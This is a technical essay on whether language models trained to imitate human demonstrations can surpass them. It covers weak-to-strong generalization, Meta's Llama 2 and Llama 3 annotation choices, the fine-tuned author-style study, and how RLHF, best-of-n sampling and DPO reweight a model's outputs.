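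Suppose an annotator who knows no chemistry writes clear answers to questions about cooking and history. A model trained on these demonstrations can learn to answer questions clearly. When asked about chemistry, it can explain clearly what it learned from chemists' writing, and it will easily beat the annotator. Here the annotator taught the model what to do with knowledge it got elsewhere.

#### Strong students with weak supervisors

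OpenAI researchers tested this idea directly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a strong model could learn from a much weaker one without sinking to its level. They wanted to know how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves, and they used a weak model as a stand-in for the people. Their method had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. It makes many mistakes.
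2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on these labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

They reported how much of the gap between the small model and the best version of the large one the student recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60% and the large model can reach 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap, and one that copies the supervisor perfectly has recovered none of it.

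The students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks with two possible answers each, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the supervisor was only slightly weaker, but almost none with the weakest supervisors. They did worst at predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, usually recovering about 10% of the gap.

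Each student had a single supervisor, so it could not average over many demonstrators. Burns and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to pretraining. A large model can already tell fairly well whether a review is positive, for example, and even unreliable labels are enough to identify that as the task. On many tasks, prompting the largest models with five correct examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them, which suggests that they had most of the ability before fine-tuning.

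This result is consistent with the proof that an exact copy can't beat its best demonstrator, because the students were not exact copies. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited labels a student would imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. They saw signs of this when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had finished a single pass over the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap. Finding that moment required correct answers, which a developer who depends on weak supervisors wouldn't have.

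Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. A small model's mistakes may be effectively arbitrary for a large model, and so harder to learn than the task itself. The result is weaker evidence that a model can surpass human demonstrators, because pretrained models have been trained on a great deal of human writing, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate people more easily than these students imitated small models.

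They also added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when those differ from the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. This training is no longer pure imitation, though it still uses no correct answers.

#### How much pretraining it takes

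Later work supports the explanation. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students began to beat their supervisors only when they started from later checkpoints, and the change was fairly abrupt.

The same paper analyses a simplified student mathematically. Let $w$ be the student's parameters, $v_*$ the correct ones and $d$ the distance between them. Training on the supervisor's labels changes $w$ in the direction opposite to the gradient $\nabla L$, and near the correct parameters

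$$\langle \nabla L(w),\; w - v_* \rangle \;\ge\; \mu d^2 - \varphi d$$

The left side measures how strongly training pulls the student towards the correct parameters. On the right, $\mu$ reflects how strong that pull would be with correct labels, and $\varphi$ limits how much the supervisor's errors can distort it. The right side is positive as long as $d$ is greater than $\varphi/\mu$, so the student keeps improving until it is about $\varphi/\mu$ from the correct parameters. After that, the supervisor's errors may stop its progress. A better supervisor has a smaller $\varphi$, so the student can get closer.

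All this holds only if the student starts near enough to the correct parameters, and in the theory, pretraining puts it there. From a random start, the simplified student learns nothing useful even from correct labels. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other theorists have found weak-to-strong gains without pretraining under different assumptions, so pretraining may not be essential in general. Still, their checkpoint results are good evidence that it matters for language models.

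*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar view of the limits through a different analysis. It attributes them to the weak supervisor's quality and the training objective, and recommends against training for too long. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's advantage over the supervisor is at least as large as their disagreement.

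#### Who counts as a demonstrator

Burns and colleagues' student models beat the models that labelled their training data, but not necessarily everyone they had learned from, because their pretraining data included text by people who could do the tasks well. The researchers call this pretraining leakage and say it may have made their results look too good.

So whether a model can exceed its source by imitation depends on which sources count. A fine-tuned model can clearly do better than its annotators when its pretraining data came from people who knew more. This matters to a developer, who pays only the annotators and might otherwise assume that they need to be experts in everything. But outperforming the annotators doesn't show that the model can do more than people in general can.

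### Writing with no single right answer

Chess moves, facts and yes-or-no labels are easy to vote on. But two good writers asked for a short story will almost never write the same one, so the good answers split the vote.

Suppose that 90% of demonstrators open a story well, in twelve different ways that each account for 7.5% of the data, and that the other 10% all use the same cliché. At temperature 1, the model opens well 90% of the time. At temperature 0, it uses the cliché every time, because no other opening is as common. The most likely answer is the most conventional one, which may be a fault in fiction. The model also generates one token at a time, so taking the most likely token at every step can produce a story that hardly any demonstrator would have written.

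Parts of a text do have a right answer. One InstructGPT contractor wrote that jobless claims had risen from 860,000, when the figure in the report was 866,000. If ten contractors had summarised that report, most would have copied the figure correctly, and a model at a low temperature would have followed the majority. The same applies to spelling and grammar. Denoising can therefore make prose more accurate and correct, which may be why Stiennon and colleagues preferred temperature 0 for summaries, which leave a writer less freedom than stories do. But it gives little reason to expect a better plot or a more distinctive voice than the demonstrators'.

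#### Models fine-tuned on authors' books

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a striking result on literary writing, obtained without voting. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, including Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They bought the authors' books, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each excerpt. They then trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's text, so the excerpts served as demonstrations by a famous writer.

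For the comparison, they hired 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. For each author, three of them received 20 sample excerpts, notes on the author's style and a description of a passage that the researchers had kept out of the training data. They wrote up to 450 words in the author's manner, with no time limit, for $75. The author's fine-tuned model wrote its own version of the same passage. The same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the excerpts without knowing where they came from. The estimated win rates for the fine-tuned models were:

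| | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

A 58% win rate means about 1.4 wins for every loss. The paper's summary instead gives odds ratios, such as 1.87 for the experts' judgments of quality, which is easy to misread as nearly two wins for every loss. The general readers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. The experts agreed much more often, so their smaller preference is probably the better evidence about quality.

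Fine-tuning made a large difference. When the researchers gave unmodified chat models the same instructions as the human writers, the experts strongly preferred the human excerpts on both measures. A detection program flagged 97% of these models' excerpts as machine-written, compared with 3% after fine-tuning. The experts had tended to reject flagged excerpts, partly because of clichés, but this tendency largely disappeared with the fine-tuned models. The results varied little with how much an author had written. That would make sense if GPT-4o already had most of the necessary ability from its earlier training and the books mainly steered it toward a particular way of writing.

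This study comes close to showing a model that outperforms expert writers through imitation, but several details limit what it says about the demonstrators' level:

- The human competitors were not the demonstrators. The models learned from Atwood and Rushdie, and they competed with less established writers who were imitating Atwood and Rushdie.
- The writers worked from 20 excerpts in someone else's voice, while each model had trained on the author's books.
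- GPT-4o had already been through preference learning, so demonstrations were not the only source of its ability.
- The outputs were not raw samples. In rare cases, the researchers generated an excerpt again because it copied the author's text or left out part of the content. They also had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies.
- Each model contributed one excerpt, so the result rests on 30 machine-written texts.

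A vote among demonstrators can't explain the wins, because the researchers sampled at temperature 1 and each model learned from only one author. The simplest explanation is that the demonstrators were better than the models' competitors. In the three-annotator example, this is like training on A's answers and beating C, which even an imperfect copy of A should do.

Chakrabarty and colleagues never asked readers to choose between the model's version and the author's original passage. They could have run this stricter test, because every excerpt corresponded to a passage the author had written, but they showed readers the original only as a guide to the author's style.

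## Did Llama 2's samples really rival its annotators' writing?

Unlike Chakrabarty and colleagues, Meta compared a fine-tuned model with the people who wrote its demonstrations, while building the chat version of Llama 2. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe the outcome in one sentence of *Llama 2*. They were surprised that the model's samples were "often competitive with SFT [supervised fine-tuning] data handwritten by human annotators", and they took this as a reason to move annotation effort from demonstrations to preferences.

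### The check on 180 examples

Touvron and colleagues at Meta first fine-tuned Llama 2 on public instruction data, but much of the available data lacked variety and quality, especially for conversation. They set aside millions of third-party examples and paid vendors for a much smaller number of better ones, which improved the model noticeably. They stopped after collecting 27,540 demonstrations because tens of thousands seemed to be enough.

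The annotators had to pass four tests. One had timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. In another, they answered at least 6 of 18 prompts, and Meta's team graded the answers. Content managers then reviewed the demonstrations, corrected small mistakes and rejected answers that needed major changes. Even so, Touvron and colleagues found that data from different vendors could produce models of markedly different quality.

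The Llama 2 paper includes two demonstrations to illustrate the high-quality data its team wanted. One politely refuses to insult the user, and the other is a rhyme for remembering the first ten elements. After a line about nitrogen, the rhyme continues, "More than eight (or Oxygen) in atmospheric make." The annotator meant that air contains more nitrogen than oxygen, which is true, but the line is hard to follow, so a model could rival it without writing very well.

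The researchers compared the human answers in the 180 examples with samples from the fine-tuned model to check the quality of the data. They give no win rate and don't say how many samples were competitive. They judged the answers themselves and don't mention hiding which ones were human. They also don't report the sampling temperature or say whether the examples came from the training set. If those examples were in it, the model had already trained twice on the human answer to each prompt and could have drawn on it.

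Meta had the means to run a stricter test. It published a comparison of its chat models with rivals such as ChatGPT, using about 4,000 prompts with three raters for each. Touvron and colleagues report no such evaluation of the annotators' answers. Without one, a close match could mean that the model was good or that some of the demonstrations were poor.

### What an exact copy would score

Almost any model would be "often competitive" with the three annotators in the earlier example, A, B and C, who answer well 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. Suppose a judge compares each of the model's answers with one from a random annotator and counts a tie as half a win.

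| Model answers well | At least as good as the annotator | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (C's level) | 65% | 40% |
| 70% (exact copy) | 79% | 50% |
| 90% (A's level) | 93% | 60% |
| 100% | 100% | 65% |

Even a model no better than C would match or beat the human answer about two times out of three.

The averaging argument predicts the second row for SFT at temperature 1, so anyone who believes in a ceiling would expect parity with typical annotators. Parity doesn't prove there is a ceiling, though, because a model could also match its annotators on its way to a higher level.

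To test for a ceiling, Meta would have had to compare the model with its best annotators. A model limited to A's level would win 50% of the time against A, and a perfect one would win 55%. A blind test with 180 comparisons could probably distinguish the two models if ties were allowed, because the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way. If the judge had to pick a winner every time, flipping a coin between equally good answers, the margin would be about 7 points, too wide to distinguish them.

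The check is weak evidence against the idea that an imitator falls far below its demonstrators. The researchers would probably have noticed if errors had compounded badly, but they might have missed false statements. In a study by Gudibande and colleagues, crowd workers rated most of an imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, even though the imitator had much less factual knowledge.

#### A similar decision about safety

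Meta made the same switch for safety training. Annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and safe responses to them. After a few thousand of these demonstrations, Touvron and colleagues moved entirely to RLHF. They explain that the model's safe answers were often more detailed than "what the average annotator writes".

This comparison favours the model because it leaves out the model's unsafe answers and uses the average annotator as the standard. In the three-annotator example, an exact copy would look perfect if the judge saw only its good answers. More detail isn't always better either, and Touvron and colleagues later acknowledge that the finished model sometimes gives too many safety details.

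### The claim of a cap

Touvron and colleagues make a much stronger claim in their closing discussion. They say that even proficient annotators vary widely in their writing. They also say that a model trained on the annotators' demonstrations learns all of this variation, including the worst work, and that its performance is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators".

The averaging argument supports the point about variation, but it also implies that a model that copied its annotators exactly would, on average, write only as well as the average annotator, well below the best. A cap at the level of the most skilled annotators therefore makes more sense as a limit on the model's best answers than on its typical ones.

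Touvron and colleagues cite no experiment for the cap. It would hold for a model that copied the demonstrations exactly, but Llama 2 had already trained on 2 trillion tokens of text, some of which must have been written by better writers than the annotators. The same discussion includes an example of how much a model can bring from pretraining. The researchers trained the model on about 1,000 demonstrations related to dates, such as a question about how long ago Barack Obama became president. In dozens of manual tests, the model could then organise its knowledge by time, and they concluded that it had already learned more about time than people had assumed.

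#### Judging better than one can write

Touvron and colleagues think that RLHF can help a model exceed its annotators' level. The model may try ways of writing that even the best annotators wouldn't think of, and people can still say which of two answers is better. They compare judging answers to judging art, which people can appreciate and criticise without being accomplished artists.

That is plausible, but it is an analogy, not a test. Meta's researchers also suggest that annotators are "arguably" more consistent when they compare answers than when they write them, but they didn't measure consistency at both tasks on the same scale. When three raters compared answers from Meta's models and its competitors' models, their agreement was only moderate, ranging from 0.37 to 0.55 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement. It was lowest when the two models were about equally good.

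Meta's reward model for helpfulness had the same difficulty. When the annotator had marked one answer as significantly better, the model chose that answer 81% of the time. When the annotator saw a negligible difference or was unsure, the model matched the annotator's choice 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges may therefore be very good at removing bad answers but much less useful for choosing between two excellent ones. A model needs judges that can choose between excellent answers if it is to go beyond its best annotators.

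#### Scores before and after RLHF

Touvron and colleagues illustrate the benefit of RLHF by plotting the reward scores of successive versions of the model, starting with the SFT version. Each curve shows how common each score is among one version's answers. As training goes on, the worst answers gradually disappear and the curves shift towards higher scores.

The scores come from Meta's own reward model, as Lambert explains in Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a review written when the model came out. He adds that higher scores mean better answers if the reward model works correctly. RLHF trains the model to score highly with a reward model, so some increase would appear even if people saw no improvement. Meta also had other evidence of progress. Human ratings broadly agreed with the reward scores, and with GPT-4 as judge, the latest version beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time, although the gains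 were smaller than those measured by Meta's reward model.

The plot includes only versions of the model, so it can't show whether any of them surpassed the annotators. A model that gave only the annotators' good answers would beat the best annotator's average without writing anything new. Lowering the temperature can also remove scattered mistakes, as in the chess experiment, but the plot has no curve for the SFT model at different temperatures. For most of the RLHF versions, Meta fine-tuned on the highest-scoring samples, which is itself a form of supervised training.

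RLHF also made the third version of the model worse than earlier ones at producing rhyming lines in poems. Touvron and colleagues fixed this by adding the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data.

### Two studies of writing that mostly test labelling

Touvron and colleagues also claim that language models write better than human annotators on certain tasks, and that this superior writing is "fundamentally driven by RLHF". They cite two studies of ChatGPT from early 2023.

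In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT and crowd workers label 6,183 tweets and news articles, for instance by deciding whether a tweet was about content moderation or whether it supported repealing a particular law. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average, but the study didn't test writing.

Accuracy here meant agreement with research assistants trained for the task, so ChatGPT could at best have matched them. Two runs of ChatGPT at temperature 1 gave the same label 91% of the time, compared with 79% for two trained assistants and 56% for two crowd workers. But this consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a program that gave every tweet the same label would be perfectly consistent.

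Labelling is more like comparing answers than writing them. So if the study has any bearing on Meta's decision, it is a reason to ask whether people are needed to compare answers, which is the work Meta was giving them more of.

Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, come closer to testing writing. They gave ChatGPT 795 tweets that human annotators had labelled as implicitly hateful, and asked it to say whether each one was hateful and explain why in one sentence. ChatGPT agreed with the label 80% of the time. Every tweet had the same label, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100%, and the 80% can't be read as ordinary accuracy.

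Crowd workers then rated explanations for 100 of the tweets from 1 to 7. ChatGPT's explanations scored 5.39 for clarity and the human ones 4.68, but the two did not differ significantly in how informative they were. The human explanations came from an existing dataset in which annotators had noted what each tweet implied, and the one example that Huang and colleagues print is only a few words long. ChatGPT had been asked to explain its decision in a full sentence, so it may have scored higher for clarity because its task was different.

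Neither study compares ChatGPT with a version that had only supervised training, so neither can show that RLHF caused its success. The crowd workers also weren't ChatGPT's demonstrators, so the fact that it beat them is no evidence for or against a limit set by demonstrations.

Huang and colleagues also found that explanations can change people's judgement. They asked crowd workers to judge the tweets that ChatGPT had not called hateful, scoring "hateful" as 1 and "not hateful" as −1. The average was −0.41 when the workers saw only the tweet, −0.52 when they also saw ChatGPT's explanation and 0.29 when they saw the human-written one instead. These workers' verdicts depended partly on which explanation they read, though people may still be able to judge writing they couldn't have produced. The researchers warn that ChatGPT could mislead people when it is wrong.

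#### When crowd workers use chatbots

Some of the "human" text in comparisons from this period may also have come from language models. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts in June 2023. They trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries and recorded the workers' keystrokes to check its results. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the summaries came from a language model, depending on how strict they made the classifier.

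The study covers only 46 summaries by 44 people, on a task that the researchers chose partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. It is not evidence about Meta's annotators, who were recruited through vendors and had to pass writing tests. But if annotators use a chatbot, a test of a model against "human" answers partly compares two models.

### Cheaper or better

Meta's decision has a more practical justification that doesn't depend on demonstrations setting a ceiling. Touvron and colleagues say many of them initially preferred demonstrations for their denser signal. A 200-token demonstration gives the model 200 predictions to learn from, whereas a comparison gives it one judgment. They changed their minds after reinforcement learning proved effective, "particularly given its cost and time effectiveness".

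In Meta's procedure, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers sampled from different versions of the model, chose the better one and said how much better it was. The model wrote the answers, which was the slow part of the work. Meta collected a new batch of comparisons each week, using answers from its latest models so that the reward model could learn to judge their current output.

By the end, Meta had 1,418,091 comparisons, or about 51 for every demonstration. Unless writing an answer took nearly as long as making 51 comparisons, Meta put far more human effort into preferences than into demonstrations. Interconnects gives two estimates of the market price of this preference data, one above $8 million and the other about $25 million.

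To show that comparisons were also a better use of money than demonstrations, Meta would have had to spend the same amount on more or better demonstrations and see which model was better. Touvron and colleagues don't report this experiment, but they do report that the reward model kept improving with more comparisons, without levelling off, and that later versions of the chat model did better. These results give the cost argument some support, although they don't measure the saving.

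The 180 examples fit the cost argument too. If a model already answers as well as its annotators, more demonstrations from the same people will probably add little. But demonstrations from better writers might add a lot, so a developer can't tell from parity whether to change the training method or hire different people. The choice of writers mattered at Meta, where results varied markedly between vendors.

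None of this evidence supports the claim that demonstrations cap a model's ability and that preferences remove the cap. Lambert said in 2023 that he knew of no earlier paper claiming that RLHF raises a model's ceiling, and that other groups tended to present it as a tool for style or safety. Touvron and colleagues stated the idea clearly, but even if they were wrong about the cap, comparisons could have been a better investment for Meta than demonstrations.

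### Who writes demonstrations now

After Llama 2, Meta kept supervised training but largely stopped relying on people to write the answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with an SFT stage and a preference stage. For each prompt collected from annotators, a recent version of Llama 3 usually wrote 10 to 30 answers, and a reward model picked one for the training set. Meta added other model-written data for particular skills and small amounts of human-curated data.

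Human annotations from linguists and native speakers made up 2.4% of the examples in the multilingual part of the dataset. For very long documents, Meta relied mainly on earlier versions of Llama 3 because reading them is tedious for people.

After choosing the better of two answers, Llama 2's annotators could still improve it by editing it themselves or telling the model what to change. Meta ranked the edited answer above both originals when it trained the reward model. This ranking only makes sense if annotators can often improve the model's samples, even when those samples are competitive with what the annotators would write from scratch.

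Meta used more than 2.7 million programming examples written by models. It acknowledged that intensive human annotation could in theory have fixed its model's coding problems, but described synthetic data as cheaper, easier to produce in bulk and "unconstrained by the expertise level of annotators".

Demonstrations written by a model can also limit the model trained on them. Training on answers from a larger, more capable model helped the versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. But when Meta trained the largest version, with 405 billion, on its own programming answers, it didn't improve and could even get worse. The averaging argument implies no gain in this case, because a model that exactly imitates its own samples performs as it did before.

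Meta solved this by running the code. A program checked each solution for errors and tested it, and the model revised solutions that failed. Only conversations that passed every check went into the dataset, and in about 20% of cases the model had corrected its first solution. The checks gave the model information that wasn't in its original samples.

#### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Later developers have also turned to synthetic data, largely for practical reasons. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, attributes the growing role of synthetic data to a shortage of human-written material and the time and labour that annotation takes. It does not claim that human writing had reached a limit. The developers started with one to two million examples from human annotators and open collections, then generated new prompts and selected model answers in much the same way as Meta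 had for Llama 3.

*Motif 3* (2026) took most of its demonstrations from the Nemotron family of datasets and added synthetic data. Its developers also trained a preliminary model to find decisions that were likely to go wrong in failed attempts at multi-step tasks, then added corrected actions for similar situations to the training set. As in DAgger, the learner's own failures determine which demonstrations it needs, but the preliminary model only helped to build the data, and the final model started again from the pretrained checkpoint.

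*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the developers often used answers from older versions of their own model, particularly when an answer was supposed to draw on what the model knew. This reduces the mismatch that human writers can introduce between the answers and the model's knowledge. For questions that needed current information or unavailable tools, the developers also removed answers in which the model guessed instead of saying that it couldn't know. Vendors wrote some of the long-document tasks, and people wrote the criteria for judging the answers.

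Human demonstrations can still help when people do something better than current models. *TeachLM* (2025) reports that frontier models did worse than human tutors on six measures of tutoring, and that fine-tuning on data from real tutors improved the models on all six. The fine-tuned models talked less, asked fewer but more open-ended questions, and learned more about a student before starting to teach. The developers designed the measures and ran the tests with a model playing the student. The only human testers were members of their team pretending to be students.

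## Does learning from preferences lift the limit?

Meta's argument for preferences depends on people being able to recognise good writing that they couldn't produce. If they can, their comparisons can teach a model things that no demonstration contains. OpenAI had tested this before Llama 2, in two projects that compared trained models with the people whose answers the models had learned to imitate.

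### What a comparison adds

Stiennon and colleagues give an example from their work on summarising Reddit posts. A 20-year-old man wanted tips for his first ever date, cycling to the beach the next day. He mentioned that he had once had a girlfriend for three years without going on any dates. His own summary began, "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which sounds as if the relationship had just ended. A model trained on comparisons wrote that he was going on his first ever date, cycling to the beach, and would like advice on what to do and bring. Most readers could tell that the model's summary fits the post better, including readers who couldn't have written it. SFT on this post would train a model to write the man's summary, while training on a comparison of the two favours the better summary, which no person wrote.

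Judging isn't always much easier than writing, though. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. Contractors took about 15 minutes to research and write an answer and about 10 minutes to compare two. Two contractors agreed on the better answer 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Comparisons also get harder as a model improves. The researchers on Stiennon's team agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a person's summary with a supervised model's, but about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model after reinforcement learning. Agreement reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, so some of the disagreement probably came from one judge missing something.

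People can't judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a reward model to predict their choices. Stiennon and colleagues started from a copy of the supervised model and added an output that gives a single score, $r(x, y)$, to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. If a person preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

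The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a predicted probability that a person will prefer the first answer. A gap of 1 gives a probability of 73%. The loss is then 0.31 if the person prefers the first answer and 1.31 if not. The loss depends only on the gap, so the zero point is arbitrary, and the researchers set it at the average score of the human summaries.

The gap between two answers' scores depends on how often judges disagree. If 73% of judges prefer one answer, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1, and if 95% prefer it, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 3. If all the judges prefer it, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so the comparisons don't show how much better the answer is.

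### From scores to better answers

Suppose that one in 20 of a model's answers to some prompt is better than anything its annotators would write. If the model writes 64 answers, the chance that at least one is this good is

$$1 - 0.95^{64} = 96\%$$

Suppose a model writes an exceptional answer only 5% of the time. If the developer samples 64 answers to each question, and a judge always picks out an exceptional one when there is one, users will see an exceptional answer almost every time. This method, called best-of-n sampling, requires no further training of the model that writes the answers, but each reply takes 64 times as much computation to generate.

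RLHF tries to build the same improvement into the model. Stiennon and colleagues gave each summary $y$ that the model wrote a reward of

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $p$ is the model in training and $p_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised model it started from. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Averaged over the model's answers, the reward equals

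$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*), \qquad p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities in $p^*$ add up to 1. Training can't change $Z(x)$, so the reward is highest when $p$ equals $p^*$. SFT pulls a model towards the mixture of its demonstrators. RLHF pulls it towards a reweighted version of what it already writes, with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

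For example, the exceptional answer might have a probability of 5% and score one point higher than a single ordinary answer that has the other 95%.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Probability of the exceptional answer |
|---|---|
| Before training | 5% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 28% |
| 0.25 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% |

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would have the opposite effect, reducing the exceptional answer's probability from 5% to 0.3%. Unlike denoising, a reward can make a rare answer more likely.

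#### What the model can reach

An answer that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, whatever its score. Language models give every possible text some probability, so this isn't a strict limit. Stiennon and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05, so one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. By the formula, even an answer that starts with a probability of one in 100 million should become the usual answer if it scores one point higher than the others.

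In practice, the model has to write an answer before anyone can score it. Training ran for a million summaries, so an answer that rare would almost certainly never have appeared. The optimum $p^*$ therefore indicates the direction of training, but real training can stop well short of it.

A model can still reach some very rare answers by learning their parts separately. Suppose an excellent answer needs three unusual choices, each with a probability of 5%, so that only one answer in 8,000 contains all three. If each choice adds a point of reward, the model can learn it from answers that contain that choice alone. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the probability of each choice rises to 74%, and 41% of answers then contain all three. This depends on the judge rewarding partial improvements. If the choices earn reward only in combination, the model must find the combination by luck.

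### Feedback-trained models against their demonstrators

The demonstrations in the Reddit project were users' summaries of their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues trained supervised models to imitate these summaries, then collected about 65,000 comparisons and trained further models with RLHF. Hired judges compared the users' summaries with the models' summaries, which were all generated at temperature 0.

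| Model | Preferred to the user's own summary |
|---|---|
| Supervised, 13 billion parameters | 43% |
| RLHF, 1.3 billion | 61% |
| RLHF, 6.7 billion | about 70% |
| RLHF, 6.7 billion, adjusted for length | about 65% |

The largest supervised model did worse than its demonstrators even with the help of a low sampling temperature, while a model a tenth of its size beat the demonstrators after RLHF. Length accounts for part of the improvement, because the RLHF models learned to write longer summaries, which tend to cover more of the post. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explains about a third of the gap between the supervised and RLHF models.

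The demonstrators weren't hard to beat. Judges gave full marks to only 23% of the users' summaries, compared with 20% for the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model and 45% for the RLHF model of the same size. In a separate collection of news articles, judges preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. The team read 20 cases where that preference was strong. In 13, the human summary left out a key point, probably because its author expected readers to have seen the headline, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article. A supervised model called T5, sampled at a low temperature, also beat these summaries, largely by copying from the articles. Since imitation can also beat weak demonstrations, beating them doesn't by itself show that preferences were necessary.

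#### Answers written with a web browser

*WebGPT* offers a fairer test, because its demonstrators were paid contractors and their instructions closely matched the criteria that the judges used. They searched the web, collected quotations and wrote answers that cited them, mostly to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons. They cloned the demonstrators' behaviour with SFT, trained a reward model and tried both best-of-64 sampling and reinforcement learning. With their largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, judges chose between answers as follows, with ties counting as half a win:

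| Comparison | First one preferred |
|---|---|
| Clone with best-of-64, against the demonstrators | 56% |
| Clone with best-of-64, against the clone alone | 68% |
| Clone after reinforcement learning, against the clone alone | 58% |

The researchers took the 56% as a sign that human feedback is essential, because they wouldn't expect imitation alone to exceed 50%. But they added that imitation might do so "by producing a less noisy policy", and Zhang and colleagues later demonstrated this denoising effect in chess. The researchers don't report a comparison of the clone alone with the demonstrators, which would have tested this.

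Their other results allow an estimate of how often each version would beat the demonstrators, assuming that every source of answers has a place on a single scale of quality. That assumption is also built into the reward model's loss, though real preferences may not fit it exactly. The clone, which lost to best-of-64 by 68 to 32, would win about 37% of the time against the demonstrators, and the version with reinforcement learning would win about 45%. On these figures, the clone was well below its demonstrators, reinforcement learning alone didn't bring it level with them, and best-of-64 took it past them.

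The model could have won 56% of comparisons without beating the best contractors. In the earlier example of annotators A, B and C, a model that won 56% of comparisons with a randomly chosen annotator would answer well 82% of the time, which is better than the annotators' average of 70% but worse than A's 90%.

#### The same hours spent on demonstrations

Neither OpenAI project tested whether the money would have done more good if spent on demonstrations. Stiennon's team said a fair test would have required a similar amount of labelling time for high-quality demonstrations, which was too expensive.

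The figures in *WebGPT* allow a rough estimate of how much more demonstrations would have helped. The demonstrations took about 1,550 hours to collect and the comparisons about 3,600. Spending those 3,600 hours on demonstrations instead would have produced about 14,400 more, more than tripling the number. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the demonstrations raised the clone's reward score by about 0.13. If that trend had continued, a clone trained on the larger set would have beaten the original about 56% of the time, close to the 58% from reinforcement learning but far below the 68% from best-of-64.

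The calculation extrapolates a trend beyond its data, and some of the comparisons were used only for evaluation. It still suggests that much of the advantage of learning from preferences in this project came from best-of-64, which needed far more computing for each answer. The quality of the clone also mattered, since choosing its temperature and number of training passes more carefully closed much of the initial gap between it and reinforcement learning.

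Preferences couldn't have replaced the demonstrations entirely either. GPT-3 didn't know the browser's commands, so without demonstrations it would have produced nothing worth comparing.

### Pairs of weak answers

In both projects, the compared answers came from models about as good as the one in training. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that preferences can also help when both answers in a pair are worse than what the model already writes. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two answers.

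They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on the formula for $p^*$, which can be turned around to express an answer's reward through the probabilities of the trained and the starting model. Putting that expression into the reward model's loss cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

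where $p_0$ is the starting model. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. How good the preferred answer is in absolute terms doesn't enter into it.

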